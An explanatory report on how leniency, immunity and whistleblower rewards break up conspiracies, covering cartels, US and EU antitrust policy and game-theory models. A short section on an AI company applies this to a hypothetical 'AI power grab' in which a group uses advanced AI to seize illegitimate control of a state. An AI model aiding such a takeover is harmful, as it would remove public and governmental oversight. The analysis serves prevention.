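# Leniency, immunity and cooperation credit: rewarding the first conspirator to defect

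## How conspiracies hold together, and what an offer to the first defector changes

A conspiracy is an agreement between two or more people to commit a crime, and it is nearly always secret. Price-fixing rings, drug gangs, bribery schemes and coup plots are all conspiracies. Governments fight them with wiretaps, informers and heavy sentences. They also use a much older tool, offering freedom or a lighter sentence to the conspirator who turns on the others. Over the past few decades, competition authorities have published such offers as standing policy. A company in a cartel (a secret agreement among competitors to fix prices, rig bids or divide markets) can now escape punishment in the United States, the European Union and many other places if it reports the cartel before the other members do.

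The offers work, when they do, because conspiracies are hard to run. Courts won't enforce an agreement to commit a crime, so a cartel member can't sue a partner who breaks the price agreement the way a company can sue a supplier who breaks a contract. Spagnolo, in *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust*, a survey of the economics of these offers, traces most of a cartel's troubles to this. Any member can cheat, usually by secretly cutting its price and taking the others' customers, so the members have to police one another. Policing works only if they keep dealing with each other, because the penalty for cheating is the loss of the others' future cooperation. People who coordinate and watch each other for years learn a great deal about each other's crimes, so any of a conspirator's partners could testify against him, a risk that a careful burglar who works alone doesn't face.

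Niccolò Machiavelli saw the same weakness in plots against princes five centuries ago. In *Of Conspiracies*, a chapter of the *Discourses on Livy*, he warned that a plotter who confides in a malcontent gives that person a way to become contented, by informing. He also noticed that an informer needs proof. When the Roman prefect Plautianus told a tribune, Saturninus, to kill the emperor Severus, Saturninus preferred to betray the plot but feared that nobody would believe a tribune over a prefect. He therefore asked for the order in writing, and the document Plautianus gave him led to Plautianus's ruin.

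The number of conspirators matters too, though perhaps less than one would guess. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) assumes that each person who knows a secret has a small probability of leaking it each year, and that a single leak exposes the conspiracy. Grimes estimated that probability from three scandals that insiders exposed, including the US government's PRISM surveillance programme, and got figures from about 4 in a million to about 245 in a million per person per year. Three cases with very rough headcounts are thin evidence, but at the highest of those rates, Grimes's formula gives a thousand conspirators about a two-in-three chance of exposure within five years, and ten conspirators about a 1% chance. A small plot therefore has little to fear from random leaks, and more to fear from a member who has a reason to talk, such as an offer of immunity.

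### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard game-theory model of that reason is the prisoner's dilemma. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version (*Prisoner’s Dilemma*, 1997), police hold two arrested bank robbers, Tanya and Cinque, in separate cells. Each cares much more about going free than about what happens to the other. A prosecutor makes both the same offer, and each must decide without knowing what the other will do.

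| | Cinque stays silent | Cinque confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Tanya stays silent** | Both get token sentences | Tanya serves a long sentence, Cinque goes free |
| **Tanya confesses** | Tanya goes free, Cinque serves a long sentence | Both are convicted, with early parole |

Tanya does better by confessing whatever Cinque does. If Cinque stays silent, she goes free instead of serving a token sentence, and if Cinque confesses, she gets early parole instead of the long sentence. The same is true for Cinque, so both confess, and both end up worse off than if they had kept quiet. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who ran an experiment with the game in 1950, are usually credited with inventing it. The mathematician Albert Tucker came up with the prison story to explain the idea to psychologists.

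The story makes the prosecutor's job look easier than it often is. Tanya and Cinque are already in custody and will be convicted on a firearms charge whatever they do. In most cartels and plots, nobody goes to prison if nobody talks, and the profits keep coming. A member who trusts the others therefore does well by staying silent, unless the offer is worth more than the conspiracy. Silence becomes a mistake when somebody else is about to talk. The members of an undetected conspiracy may therefore all keep quiet because they expect the others to, or all race to report because they expect someone else to report. A confident cartel has neither of the reasons for coming forward that Hinloopen, Onderstal and Soetevent (2023) identify in economic models in their research review, *Corporate Leniency Programs for Antitrust*: firms expect the authorities to catch them, or they worry that another member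 will report first.

### Why conspirators often stay silent anyway

Of the things that hold conspiracies together, repeated dealings are the best studied. Two people who will meet again can reward loyalty and punish betrayal, which Tanya and Cinque cannot. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled laboratory data on 2,415 people who played the prisoner's dilemma for money. They estimate that among players with some practice, raising the chance of another round from about 10% to about 90% lifts cooperation in the opening round from roughly 20% to roughly 80%. Beginners respond much less. In many of the games, plenty of players defected even though staying loyal would have earned them more if the other player had done the same. Cooperation was high only where it was still a good bet for a player unsure what the other would do,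 which suggests that doubt alone can help break a conspiracy.

Real cartels face the same calculation. A firm that undercuts its partners can take the whole market's profit for a short while, whereas a loyal firm collects its share for as long as the cartel lasts. Adding members shrinks each share and strengthens the temptation to cheat. Yet *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) found that cartels last about five years on average, though many collapse within a year and some survive for decades. These figures come largely from detected cartels, and nobody knows how the rest compare. Cheating only occasionally ended cartels. New competitors and disputes over how to adjust the agreement when conditions changed were bigger problems. Members of the cartels that lasted tended to invest in monitoring each other, through joint sales agencies or regular reports, so they seldom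 had to retaliate.

A later study, *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, supports the same conclusion. Cartels that had agreed in advance how to compensate members when demand shifted were significantly less likely to break up, while those that punished suspected cheats were more likely to. Fair shares and good records seem to hold a cartel together better than threats do, although any member can hand the records to a prosecutor.

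The simple model leaves out loyalty. The legal scholar Neal Katyal reviewed the psychology of criminal groups in *Conspiracy Theory* (2003) and concluded that people who share an identity are harder to turn against one another. In one experiment he reviewed, players of a prisoner's dilemma learned that their opponent had already defected, so cooperating could only leave them worse off. About 5% cooperated anyway, but almost half did if they had also read a note in which the opponent, an unnamed stranger, mentioned a recent break-up. People who have worked together for years presumably feel a stronger pull, though the experiment's prize, a $30 gift certificate, is a poor stand-in for a prison term.

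Fear, as well as loyalty, keeps conspirators from defecting. Gangs kill informers, and a cartel member who defects can expect a price war. Katyal argues that the state can reduce what conspirators stand to lose by defecting, for instance with witness protection, as well as increase what they stand to lose by staying silent. Philosophers who write about conspiracy theories call a plot "defectible" when members lose little and gain much by leaving it. Dentith points out in *Suspicious conspiracy theories* that people can disagree about how defectible a given plot would be, since one person may imagine thousands of participants and another a small, committed group.

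### Three offers to the guilty, and two to the innocent

Governments make three main kinds of offer to conspirators. They differ in who receives them, and in when.

Leniency is an offer to members of a cartel, chiefly companies, and a leniency programme is the published policy that sets out its terms. The Justice Department's *Antitrust Division Updates Its Leniency Policy and Issues Revised Plain Language Answers* (2022) summarises the US version, which lets the first company or individual to report its own part in a cartel avoid prosecution if it cooperates and meets some other conditions. Other jurisdictions also give smaller discounts to later applicants.

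Immunity is a binding promise to a person, and its strength varies. The Justice Department's *Transactional Immunity Distinguished* separates transactional immunity, which bars prosecution for the offence, from use immunity, which only stops the government from using a witness's own testimony against that witness. Under use immunity, prosecutors may still bring the case if they can prove it from other evidence. Neither form protects a witness who lies on the stand. Prosecutors can also promise immunity without a statute, through a private agreement that lawyers call "letter" or "pocket" immunity. The form that matters most in what follows is first-mover immunity, which goes only to the first conspirator who reports. The Justice Department's *Leniency Policy For Individuals* (1994) comes close to this. Under the policy, a person who reports a cartel before the department has heard of it from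 anyone else faces no criminal charge, unless that person coerced others into the scheme or clearly led it.

Cooperation credit is a lighter charge or sentence for an accomplice who gives information or testimony, usually after an arrest. US federal law lets a judge impose a sentence below the normal range to reflect a defendant's "substantial assistance" in investigating or prosecuting someone else. The U.S. Sentencing Commission kept this reduction, in another form, when it deleted most other departure provisions from its guidelines in 2025.

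Rewarding conspirators who inform on each other is a much older practice than antitrust law. Katyal writes that by 1130 English law allowed an indicted person to plead guilty and accuse accomplices. The accuser won a pardon if the accomplices were convicted, but was sentenced to death if they were not. This drew out too little information. England later let magistrates promise immunity before trial to a "crown witness", who went free after making a good-faith effort to help, whatever the jury decided, and criminals began racing each other to become that witness. Spagnolo thinks modern leniency programmes add something to this tradition because they are public and general and address wrongdoers whom the authorities have not yet found, whereas a plea bargain is a private deal with somebody already caught.

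Whistleblower protection laws forbid employers to fire or otherwise punish people for reporting wrongdoing. An accountant who discovers a colleague's fraud needs this protection because they could lose their job, but they have committed no crime and need no immunity. The laws do little for an insider who has already helped commit the fraud because, unlike leniency, they do not forgive the reporter's own offences.

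Whistleblower rewards are payments, such as those the US government makes under the False Claims Act to people who expose fraud against it. The guilty can receive rewards too, and Spagnolo discusses proposals to pay the first cartel member who brings hard evidence, on top of forgiving the fine. But a reward without immunity has little appeal to someone who expects to go to prison.

### Deterring, breaking and convicting

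An offer to defectors can stop a plot from forming, break up an existing one, or help convict its members afterwards. Enforcers often cite convictions as if these proved that the offer also prevents plots and breaks them up.

Leniency is most valuable when it deters cartels, since a cartel that never forms harms nobody and costs nothing to prosecute. Would-be conspirators must believe that the scheme is worth joining and that their partners will stick to it. Heavy fines weaken the first belief. Spagnolo argues that leniency weakens the second, and can deter cartels with much lower fines, because people who expect betrayal will not start. The same reasoning supports giving the entire benefit to the first defector and nothing to the rest, because this sets each member's interest as far as possible against the group's.

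Leniency's deterrent effect is hard to measure because cartels that never form can't be observed. If leniency deterred every cartel, convictions would fall to zero, so a rise in convictions may mean better detection or more cartels. Spagnolo believed that the programmes worked but conceded that nobody knew. There are similar doubts about criminal law. Katyal argues that the threat of accomplices cooperating with prosecutors makes gang members distrust each other and spend effort on monitoring. *Abolish Conspiracy* (2026), a critique in the *Virginia Law Review*, disputes this line of argument for conspiracy law and points to the harms of surveillance, infiltration, violence and censorship.

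To break a live conspiracy, a member must know about it, have evidence to show the authorities, and have time to reach them. Plotters can deny a defector that time by acting quickly. Machiavelli advised plotters to "leave your accomplices no time to accuse you", and cited Darius of Persia. When some of the nobles plotting with Darius against a usurper asked for time to think, he threatened to denounce them all unless they acted at once. Fear of a first defector hurried them into acting, and they won. An offer that makes conspirators nervous might also hurry them, which is a much greater concern with a coup than with a cartel.

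Convictions are the easiest effect of these offers to observe. Michael Fortier knew of the plan to bomb the federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995. The prosecution needed his testimony, which supplied the only direct evidence of how Timothy McVeigh and Terry Nichols had prepared the bombing, but it came too late to prevent the attack.

### The same offer inside an AI company

An AI power grab is an attempt by a small group to use advanced AI to seize illegitimate control of a state or society. If the group worked inside an AI company, it might need engineers to build or alter the systems, security staff to look away, and managers to ask no questions. Some of these people could learn of the plan early. By the time they understood it, some might have broken the law, and whistleblower protection would not cover their crimes. A government could offer immunity to the first of them to come forward.

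An offer to the first defector from a plot to seize power would have to deter the plot or break it up before it succeeds, because a group that had taken over the state would also control its prosecutors. Most of the evidence on whether offers can do this comes from cartels. They are an imperfect guide because their members profit year after year, while people plotting to seize power gain once, at the end, and only if they succeed.

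## How an antitrust leniency programme works

The United States has the oldest leniency programme and one of the most fully documented. Price fixing, bid rigging and market division are crimes under the Sherman Act. A company faces a fine of up to $100 million, or twice the gain or loss from the cartel if that is more, and an executive faces up to ten years in prison. The Justice Department's Antitrust Division prosecutes these cases and decides who gets leniency. Its rules are in chapter *7-3.000* of the department's handbook for prosecutors. The leniency text dates from March 2024, according to White & Case's *Antitrust Division Leniency Policy* (2025). In March 2026 the department issued a single self-disclosure policy for corporate crime, but according to A&O Shearman's *U.S. DOJ releases new uniform corporate enforcement policy*, it excludes antitrust, so the separate leniency rules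 still apply to cartels.

### From the first call to the final letter

Suppose a lawyer for a bottle-cap maker happens to find emails in which the company's sales manager and two rivals agree on next year's prices. If one of the rivals has made the same discovery, hours may matter. The Division takes applications by email and voicemail. The lawyer will first want a marker, which holds the company's place in the queue while the company investigates.

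To get a marker, the lawyer must name the client, report that it has found some sign of a criminal antitrust violation, and describe the violation's general nature. The lawyer must also identify the product precisely enough for the Division to check whether leniency is still available, but doesn't need to provide proof yet. While one applicant holds a marker, nobody else can get one for the same conspiracy. If the Division refuses a marker, a likely reason is that somebody else applied first.

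The internal investigation comes next. A first marker commonly lasts about 30 days, and the Division can extend it. The company's lawyers copy files, read messages and interview the sales staff, some of whom will want their own lawyers. Without markers, the company would have to choose between confessing on a suspicion and investigating while a rival might report first. Markers make the race to report start earlier, when a company only suspects a violation.

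Once the company has supplied enough information, the Division issues a conditional leniency letter. The company must then show that it meets all the requirements and cooperate by handing over documents and bringing in employees to give interviews and, if necessary, testify. The Division normally issues the final letter only after the investigation and any resulting prosecutions have ended, which can be years after the company gave it the evidence against itself.

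An applicant may have to go to court to hold the Division to its conditional promise, as the shipping company Stolt-Nielsen did. The Division gave it a conditional letter in January 2003 for reporting a cartel among operators of chemical tankers, then withdrew the letter in 2004, alleging that the company had kept colluding after its lawyer discovered the scheme. An appeals court refused to block the prosecution in advance, and the Division obtained an indictment in 2006. A federal judge dismissed the indictment the next year, ruling that Stolt-Nielsen had kept its side of the agreement. A poorer applicant might not have been able to afford the years of litigation.

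### Who qualifies

Companies can qualify in two ways. Type A leniency is for a company that reports before the Division has opened an investigation or heard about the cartel from any other source. Type B is for a company that reports later, as long as the Division does not yet have evidence likely to convict it, nobody else has qualified first, and the Division does not think leniency would be unfair to others. In judging fairness, officials consider the nature of the crime, the applicant's role and criminal record, and how late it came forward. Individuals have a separate policy, which resembles Type A.

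| | Company, Type A | Company, Type B | Individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| **When it is available** | Before an investigation, and before any other source has told the Division | Until the Division has evidence likely to convict the applicant | Before an investigation, and before any other source has told the Division |
| **Prompt reporting after discovery** | Required | Required | No such condition |
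| **Restitution and better compliance** | Best efforts | Best efforts | No such condition |
| **Coercers and clear ringleaders** | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| **Protection for the company's people** | Guaranteed to current directors, officers and employees who cooperate | At the Division's discretion | Protects only the applicant |

The Division added the prompt-reporting condition in April 2022, in what *Antitrust Division Updates Enhancing Accessibility* (Price and Burnham, 2022) describes as the first changes to the policy since 1993. Previously, a company that discovered a cartel in its ranks had to stop taking part promptly, but it didn't have to report promptly. According to the Division's published answers to common questions, the time to report runs from when the board or the company's lawyers first learn of the conduct, so a sales manager's knowledge doesn't count. The Division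 allows time for a preliminary investigation, but a company that confirms the crime and decides not to report it loses its claim to leniency.

A company could once discover a cartel, quietly leave it, and delay confessing until a former partner looked ready to talk. Now it loses its chance at leniency if it waits too long. But a company that has already missed that chance has no leniency to gain by confessing, so it may as well stay silent and hope not to be caught.

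The exclusion of ringleaders is narrow. An applicant must not have coerced anyone into the cartel, and must clearly not have been "the leader or originator" of it. The Division interprets "the" to exclude only a single, obvious ringleader, so if two companies ran a cartel together, either could still apply. A broader exclusion would shut out many of the members with the best evidence, and would reassure the other members that the leaders could not report the cartel in exchange for leniency.

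An applicant must also use its best efforts to repay victims, repair the harm and improve its compliance programme. The company itself must confess, and admissions by a few managers are not enough. In return, under Type A, every current director, officer and employee who cooperates also escapes prosecution. The policy does not promise this to people who have left. Because this protection is guaranteed under Type A but discretionary under Type B, a sales director who could go to prison has a strong reason to want the company to apply early.

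### What changed in 1993

The Justice Department's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Antitrust Division's Leniency Program* (2008) dates the first version of the programme to 1978. That version was weak because prosecutors could still refuse leniency to a company that had confessed, and leniency was no longer available once they had opened an investigation. Division officials later estimated that it drew about one application a year.

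The Division rewrote the policy in August 1993. Under the Justice Department's *Corporate Leniency Policy*, leniency "will be granted" to a company that reports before an investigation begins and meets six conditions. The Division also extended automatic protection to cooperating employees of these companies and opened a second route, now called Type B, for companies that report after an investigation has begun. Scott Hammond, who ran the Division's criminal enforcement in the 2000s, credited these changes with raising applications to more than one a month. He explained that a company's lawyers won't advise it to confess unless they can predict what will happen next. Type B matters because cartel members have most reason to doubt one another once an investigation begins, and under the 1978 rules they could stop worrying about leniency at that point.

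Companies "rushed to report their wrongdoing", hoping to be the first to do so, Fishman (2022) writes in *U.S. Department of Justice Antitrust Division updates its Leniency Program*, though applications have since declined. The timing fits the officials' account, but they were judging their own programme, and fines had also increased. Congress raised the maximum corporate fine from $1 million to $10 million in 1990, and in 1996 the food company Archer Daniels Midland paid $100 million for its part in two cartels. Some of the companies that came forward may have been reacting to the fines.

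The auction house Christie's used the later route to escape prosecution for secretly agreeing with Sotheby's on the commissions they charged sellers. The Division began investigating the art market in 1997, so both houses would have been too late for leniency under the 1978 rules. In January 2000, more than two years into the investigation, Christie's handed over documents that proved the agreement. Sotheby's pleaded guilty and paid a $45 million fine, and a jury convicted its former chairman, Alfred Taubman, who went to prison.

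### The employee's own application

The 1994 policy for individuals lets an employee apply for leniency without the employer. *Requirements of the Individual Leniency Program*, a chapter in a legal handbook, observes that the policy deliberately creates friction between a company and its guilty employees.

When the bottle-cap company's lawyer calls the sales manager in for an interview, the manager learns that the company knows about the cartel. If the company applies first and qualifies for Type A leniency, he is safe from prosecution as long as he cooperates and still works there. But the company might fire him first, or decide not to report the cartel. He can protect himself by calling the Division that afternoon. The company could then no longer get Type A leniency, because the Division would already have heard about the cartel from someone else. The company therefore has a reason to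 request its marker before it questions him.

Individuals have no equivalent of Type B leniency. An employee who comes forward after an investigation has begun can still ask for ordinary immunity or a non-prosecution agreement, but the Division considers these requests case by case, so the employee faces roughly the same uncertainty that companies did before 1993.

### The European version

The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, adopted leniency in 1996. It can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover but can't send anyone to prison, so European leniency mainly concerns fines. Under its 1996 notice, the first company to report an undetected cartel could expect its fine to be cut by 75% to 100%, unless it had instigated the cartel or played a determining role in it. The company learned the exact reduction only at the end of the case, so, as under the American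 policy of 1978, it had to confess before it knew what it would get.

The Commission moved closer to the American model in 2002. It began offering complete immunity to the first company whose evidence allowed it to carry out a surprise inspection or prove the infringement, and it confirmed conditional immunity in writing near the start of the process. It also stopped excluding instigators, although a company that coerced others still cannot get immunity and may get only a reduction. In 2006 the Commission added markers, which it grants at its discretion, and set out a procedure for applicants to confess orally, in response to fears that American lawyers suing for damages would get hold of written confessions.

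The largest remaining difference is in the treatment of companies that come second or later. The Commission publishes a scale of fine reductions for them. After the immunity applicant, the first company to add significant evidence gets 30% to 50% off its fine, the next gets 20% to 30%, and any others get up to 20%. In the Commission's 2016 decision against a cartel of truck makers, MAN reported first and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. Volvo got a 40% reduction for cooperating, Daimler 30% and Iveco 10%.

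American prosecutors also reward latecomers, but by negotiation. The second company to come forward usually has to plead guilty, and it bargains for a lower fine in return for its help. The Commission's published scale of reductions brings it more witnesses and documents, which are useful because it has to prove its case in writing. The drawback is that companies have less to lose by coming second. A company that expects to do so can count on a reduction of up to half its fine, whereas in the United States it would face a conviction and its executives could be imprisoned.

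### Second cartels and civil lawsuits

A company that was not the first to report one cartel may also belong to another. Under a policy that the Division calls "Leniency Plus" and lawyers call "amnesty plus", the company can report the second cartel and receive leniency for it, plus a further reduction in its fine for the first. The size of the reduction depends on how strong the new evidence is, how important the second cartel is, and how likely the Division was to find it anyway. If the company keeps quiet and investigators discover the second cartel later, prosecutors can seek a harsher sentence. Suppose the bottle-cap company came second but also fixes the price of jar lids. Its lawyers now have a strong reason to search the jar-lid division's emails, and the other jar-lid makers have a new reason to worry that the company will report them. The Commission has no equivalent policy.

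Leniency doesn't protect a company from lawsuits by the cartel's victims. In the United States, cartel customers can sue for three times their losses, and each member is liable for the damage the whole cartel did. A company that confesses to the government invites these suits. Christie's escaped prosecution but still paid $256 million to settle customers' claims, the same amount as Sotheby's.

The Antitrust Criminal Penalty Enhancement and Reform Act of 2004, which Congress made permanent in 2020, reduced this penalty for confessing. A successful leniency applicant that also cooperates satisfactorily with the victims in their lawsuit owes only the actual damage from its own sales. Suppose three bottle-cap makers with equal sales overcharged their customers by a total of $90 million. Ordinarily a court could order any one of them to pay $270 million, less whatever the others had already paid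 in settlements, and that company couldn't make its partners contribute. The leniency applicant would owe $30 million. The victims can collect the rest from the other two, so the law also makes it more expensive to lose the race to confess.

The judge in the civil case decides whether the cooperation was satisfactory, so the applicant again can't be sure of its benefit when it first calls. It would also still pay $30 million, which it would avoid if the cartel were never discovered. The EU adopted a milder version of this rule in 2014. A company with immunity there is liable mainly to its own customers and suppliers, and pays other victims only if they can't recover in full from the rest of the cartel.

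### Paying the whistleblower

Until recently the Division offered people who reported cartels freedom from prosecution, but no money. On July 8, 2025 the Justice Department launched a Whistleblower Rewards Program with the US Postal Service. A person who volunteers original information can receive 15% to 30% of what the government collects, if the case produces criminal fines or other recoveries of at least $1 million.

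The Postal Service is involved because it already had legal authority to pay for information about crimes that affect it, and the Division had no such authority. The crime must therefore affect the Postal Service, its revenues or its property. Routine mailings connected with the scheme can be enough to meet this requirement, as the law firm Wiley points out in *DOJ Antitrust Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026). A cartel whose members used only email and private couriers might still fall outside it.

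Someone who took part in the crime can qualify for a reward, but the reward programme, much like the leniency policy, excludes anyone who coerced others or clearly led or originated the scheme. A guilty employee who sends in a tip without also securing leniency has confessed to prosecutors. The individual leniency policy does not prevent a successful applicant from seeking a reward, so a minor participant who reports first might hope for both. An innocent employee, such as an accounts clerk who notices odd invoices, can report without needing leniency.

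Tips from people like the clerk are the bigger change for employers. A company used to worry mainly about reports from rival companies and from its own guilty managers, who had reasons to keep quiet. Now anyone at the company with good information has a reason to call, and a single call rules out Type A leniency. The company might still get Type B if the tip has not already given the Division a strong case, but its executives would lose their guaranteed protection. Omeed Assefi, then the Division's deputy head, said "the race is faster now" because employees and their lawyers have an incentive to report before the company does. *New Whistleblower Program Adds 'Bit More Stick,' DOJ Says* (Koenig, 2026) quotes another official, who described the rewards as a complement to leniency, not a replacement.

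Assefi was announcing the first award, in January 2026. The case, described in the Justice Department's *Antitrust Division and U.S. Postal Service Make First-Ever Whistleblower Payment*, concerned an online auction site for used cars that EBLOCK had bought in November 2020. Employees of the site let a favoured buyer see other people's confidential bids, and agreed with that buyer on the most either would offer for certain cars. They also commissioned software that placed fake bids in the names of real dealerships, to push up the prices of cars the conspirators were reselling. The Division valued the scheme at $16 million. EBLOCK agreed to pay a $3.28 million criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement, which lets a company avoid conviction if it keeps to the terms. The whistleblower received $1 million, about 30 per cent of the fine, which is the top of the range for awards.

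EBLOCK did not start the scheme. According to the agreement described in Weil's *A Million Reasons to Report*, the company learned of the conduct in January 2021 and took steps to stop it, but employees at the site secretly continued. To have any chance of leniency today, a company in that position would have to report the conduct promptly as well as try to stop it.

The award is weaker evidence that rewards break up cartels. The conduct in the charges ended in February 2022, more than three years before the programme began, so the prospect of this reward can't have ended it. The department hasn't said when the tip arrived, and it is withholding the whistleblower's identity because the investigation continues, as Bloomberg Law's *Whistleblower in Bid Rigging Gets DOJ’s First $1 Million Reward* (2026) reports. Morgan Lewis' *DOJ Pays First Whistleblower Award Under Antitrust Whistleblower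 Rewards Program* (2026) reports that Assefi spoke of a "frenzy" of new reports in the programme's first months. That suggests the money attracts attention, though many of those reports could be bad.

An antitrust whistleblower also has to wait for a reward until the government collects. In October 2026 the Justice Department (2026) tried a different approach for fraud against health care and other government programmes. It will pay a whistleblower $10,000 to $30,000 once a tip leads to criminal charges, and the whistleblower will remain eligible for a larger reward later. The department reasons that people report sooner when they know roughly how much they will get and when.

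## When an offer of leniency breaks an agreement: the economic models

An offer of leniency can break a conspiracy by making it safer to cheat on the other members or more dangerous to trust them. Economists have modelled both effects since about 2000, mostly for cartels. Their models assume that conspirators are calculating, which Spagnolo considers a good description of the trained managers who run cartels. This assumption may fit gangs and political plotters less well, since loyalty and fear probably matter more to them.

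### The condition for a cartel to last

A cartel has to be profitable, and each member has to gain more by staying loyal than by betraying the others. Chen and Rey (2012), in *On the Design of Leniency Programs*, put both requirements into a simple model. Two firms sell the same product and decide in each period, say each year, whether to collude or compete. The model needs four symbols:

- *B* is the profit each firm makes from a year of collusion. If they compete, neither makes any profit.
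- *p* is the detection rate, here the chance each year that the authorities discover the cartel without a report.
- *F* is the fine each firm pays if they do.
- *δ* (delta) is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the firms care about the future. At 0.8, a dollar next year is worth 80 cents today.

A loyal firm expects to make *B* − *pF* every year. (Chen and Rey assume at first that a cartel can start again as soon as the authorities have fined it.) That stream of profits is worth (*B* − *pF*)/(1 − *δ*) today. A firm that secretly undercuts its partner takes the whole market for a year and earns 2*B*, but it still risks the fine for that year. Its partner then competes for ever, so the cheat earns nothing afterwards. The cartel lasts only if

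(*B* − *pF*) / (1 − *δ*) ≥ 2*B* − *pF*

The left side is the value of continued collusion. The right side is the gain from cheating plus the payoff afterwards, which is zero in this model.

Suppose the detection rate is 20%, the fine is 20 and *δ* is 0.8. The expected fine is 4 a year, so the cartel is profitable whenever *B* is above 4. But if *B* is 5, loyalty is worth 5 and cheating is worth 6, so the cartel can't last even though both firms would like it to. If *B* is 6, loyalty is worth 10 and cheating is worth 8, so the cartel lasts.

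Leniency changes the right side. A firm that undercuts its partner can now report the cartel at the same time, and full immunity removes its risk of a fine. When *B* is 6, cheating is worth 12, more than the 10 from loyalty, so the cartel breaks up. Spagnolo, who described this effect in 2004, calls it protection from fines, and Harrington calls it the deviator amnesty effect in a 2008 model.

The effect can't be larger than the fine the cheat expected to pay, which is 4 in this example. At a detection rate of 1%, the expected fine would be only 0.2, and few cartels would be fragile enough for that to matter. In Chen and Rey's model, if the authorities never discovered cartels on their own, immunity would deter none of them and only a reward would work.

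Massimo Motta and Michele Polo published the first model of leniency in a repeated game in 2003, but they missed the effect because they assumed that the authorities could not convict a firm once it had cheated on its cartel. Such a firm had no fine to fear and therefore no use for immunity. They concluded that leniency works only if firms can still apply after an investigation has begun, and that the authorities need not favour the first applicant. Spagnolo traces both conclusions to the assumption, which he and Patrick Rey later dropped. Motta and Polo's main result has held up better. Leniency during an investigation lowers the fines that cartel members expect, but it also makes convictions more likely and saves resources that investigators can use to look for other cartels. In their model, these benefits usually outweigh the effect of lower expected fines.

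A firm can have other reasons to report when it cheats. A report can bring fines for its competitors and prison terms for their managers, which weaken those firms just as competition resumes. Reporting can also soften the price war that the others would start in revenge. Firms will fight a very costly price war only if they expect to go back to colluding afterwards, and a report makes that less likely if the authorities punish repeat offenders more severely.

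### Two conspirators and one offer

Cartel members can cheat without confessing, by cutting their prices. People in a one-off plot can often only stay silent or report. Suppose two conspirators will each gain 10 if they complete their plot, and have already received 2 of that. The chance of detection is 20% and the penalty is 20. If both stay silent, each can expect 10 minus 20% of 20, which is 6. If either reports, the plot ends and anyone without immunity is convicted. The authorities give immunity only to the first conspirator who reports.

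| | The other stays silent | The other reports |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay silent** | 6 | −18 |
| **Report** | 2 | −8 |

A conspirator who reports alone keeps the 2 already earned. One who stays silent while the other reports also keeps the 2 but pays the penalty of 20, for a net payoff of −18. If both report, each has an even chance of being first, so each one's expected payoff is −8, the average of 2 and −18.

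Without the offer of immunity, reporting is never better than silence. It brings a certain penalty of 20, and it only equals silence when the other conspirator also reports. With the offer, the better choice depends on what each expects the other to do. A conspirator who is sure the other will stay silent does better by staying silent too (6 rather than 2), while one who is sure of betrayal does better by reporting (−8 rather than −18). If *x* is the chance of betrayal, silence is worth 6 − 24*x* on average and reporting is worth 2 − 10*x*, so silence is better only if *x* is below 4/14, or about 29%. Both conspirators have to be this confident, and each has to believe that the other is.

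Changing one number at a time shows what the offer depends on.

| Version of the example | Silence is the better choice if the chance of betrayal is below |
|---|---|
| Immunity for the first reporter, as above | 29% |
| Detection rate of 0% | 44% |
| Detection rate of 30% | 17% |
| Detection rate of 50% | Reporting is always better |
| Everyone who confesses after the first reporter pays half the penalty | 44% |
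| The plot is worth 100 to each conspirator | 90% |
| Immunity plus a reward of 3 | 8% |
| Immunity plus a reward of 5 | Reporting is always better |

Immunity alone works through distrust. Two conspirators who fully trust each other can ignore it, unless they think the authorities are likely to catch them anyway. If they distrust each other, immunity can work even at a detection rate of zero, because each still has to fear the other. Hinloopen and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment in which leniency was effective under these conditions.

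A large enough reward can break the agreement even when the conspirators trust each other. With a reward of 5, a conspirator who reports alone gets 7, compared with 6 from joint silence. If both report, each can expect −5.5, compared with −18 for staying silent while the other reports. Reporting is therefore better whatever the other does. The reward has to be more than 4 because a conspirator who reports gives up the remaining 8 from the plot but avoids an expected penalty of 4. Smaller rewards also help, because a conspirator offered immunity then needs less doubt about the other to prefer reporting.

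The incentive to report depends heavily on how much the plot is worth. If it is worth 100 to each conspirator, a member would report for immunity alone only if betrayal seemed about 90% likely, and a reward would have to exceed 94 to persuade a member who trusted the others. A heavier penalty would help offset the effect of a larger prize. The example also leaves out retaliation by former partners, which would make silence more attractive.

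### Where distrust comes from

The example has two stable outcomes, in which the conspirators either both stay silent or both report. Game theorists have two standard rules for predicting which will happen. Under one, players settle on the outcome that is best for all of them, which here is silence. Under the other, called risk dominance, each player chooses the action that does better on average against a partner who is equally likely to stay silent or report. Silence averages −6 and reporting −3, so this rule favours reporting. Spagnolo used risk dominance to model what officials call a breakdown of trust. He found that even moderate leniency makes it riskier to stay in a cartel, and that the risk rises more if only the first reporter qualifies.

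In models where everyone knows everything, firms form a cartel only if they foresee that it will hold. Only members of cartels that existed before the authorities announced the leniency programme would ever report. Real firms do report, so something must change after the cartel has formed.

Cartel members may have different information about their risk of conviction. A sales manager may have heard that a customer has complained, but not know whether the other firms have heard it too. Harrington's *Corporate Leniency Programs When Firms Have Private Information* (2013) examines a cartel in which each member has its own estimate of how likely the authorities are to convict them without a cooperating firm. A firm may report because it fears conviction, which Harrington calls the prosecution effect, or because it fears that another firm will report first, which he calls the pre-emption effect.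 Even a firm that thinks conviction is unlikely could report, because another member may have seen something more worrying.

Gärtner (2013), in *Corporate Leniency in a Dynamic World*, shows that conspirators can race to report even if they all have the same information, as long as the future is uncertain. In this model, the detection rate moves up or down at random as news arrives, such as a raid on another company or the collapse of a related cartel. If the rate rises far enough (above 40% in the two-conspirator example), each firm will report regardless of what the other does.

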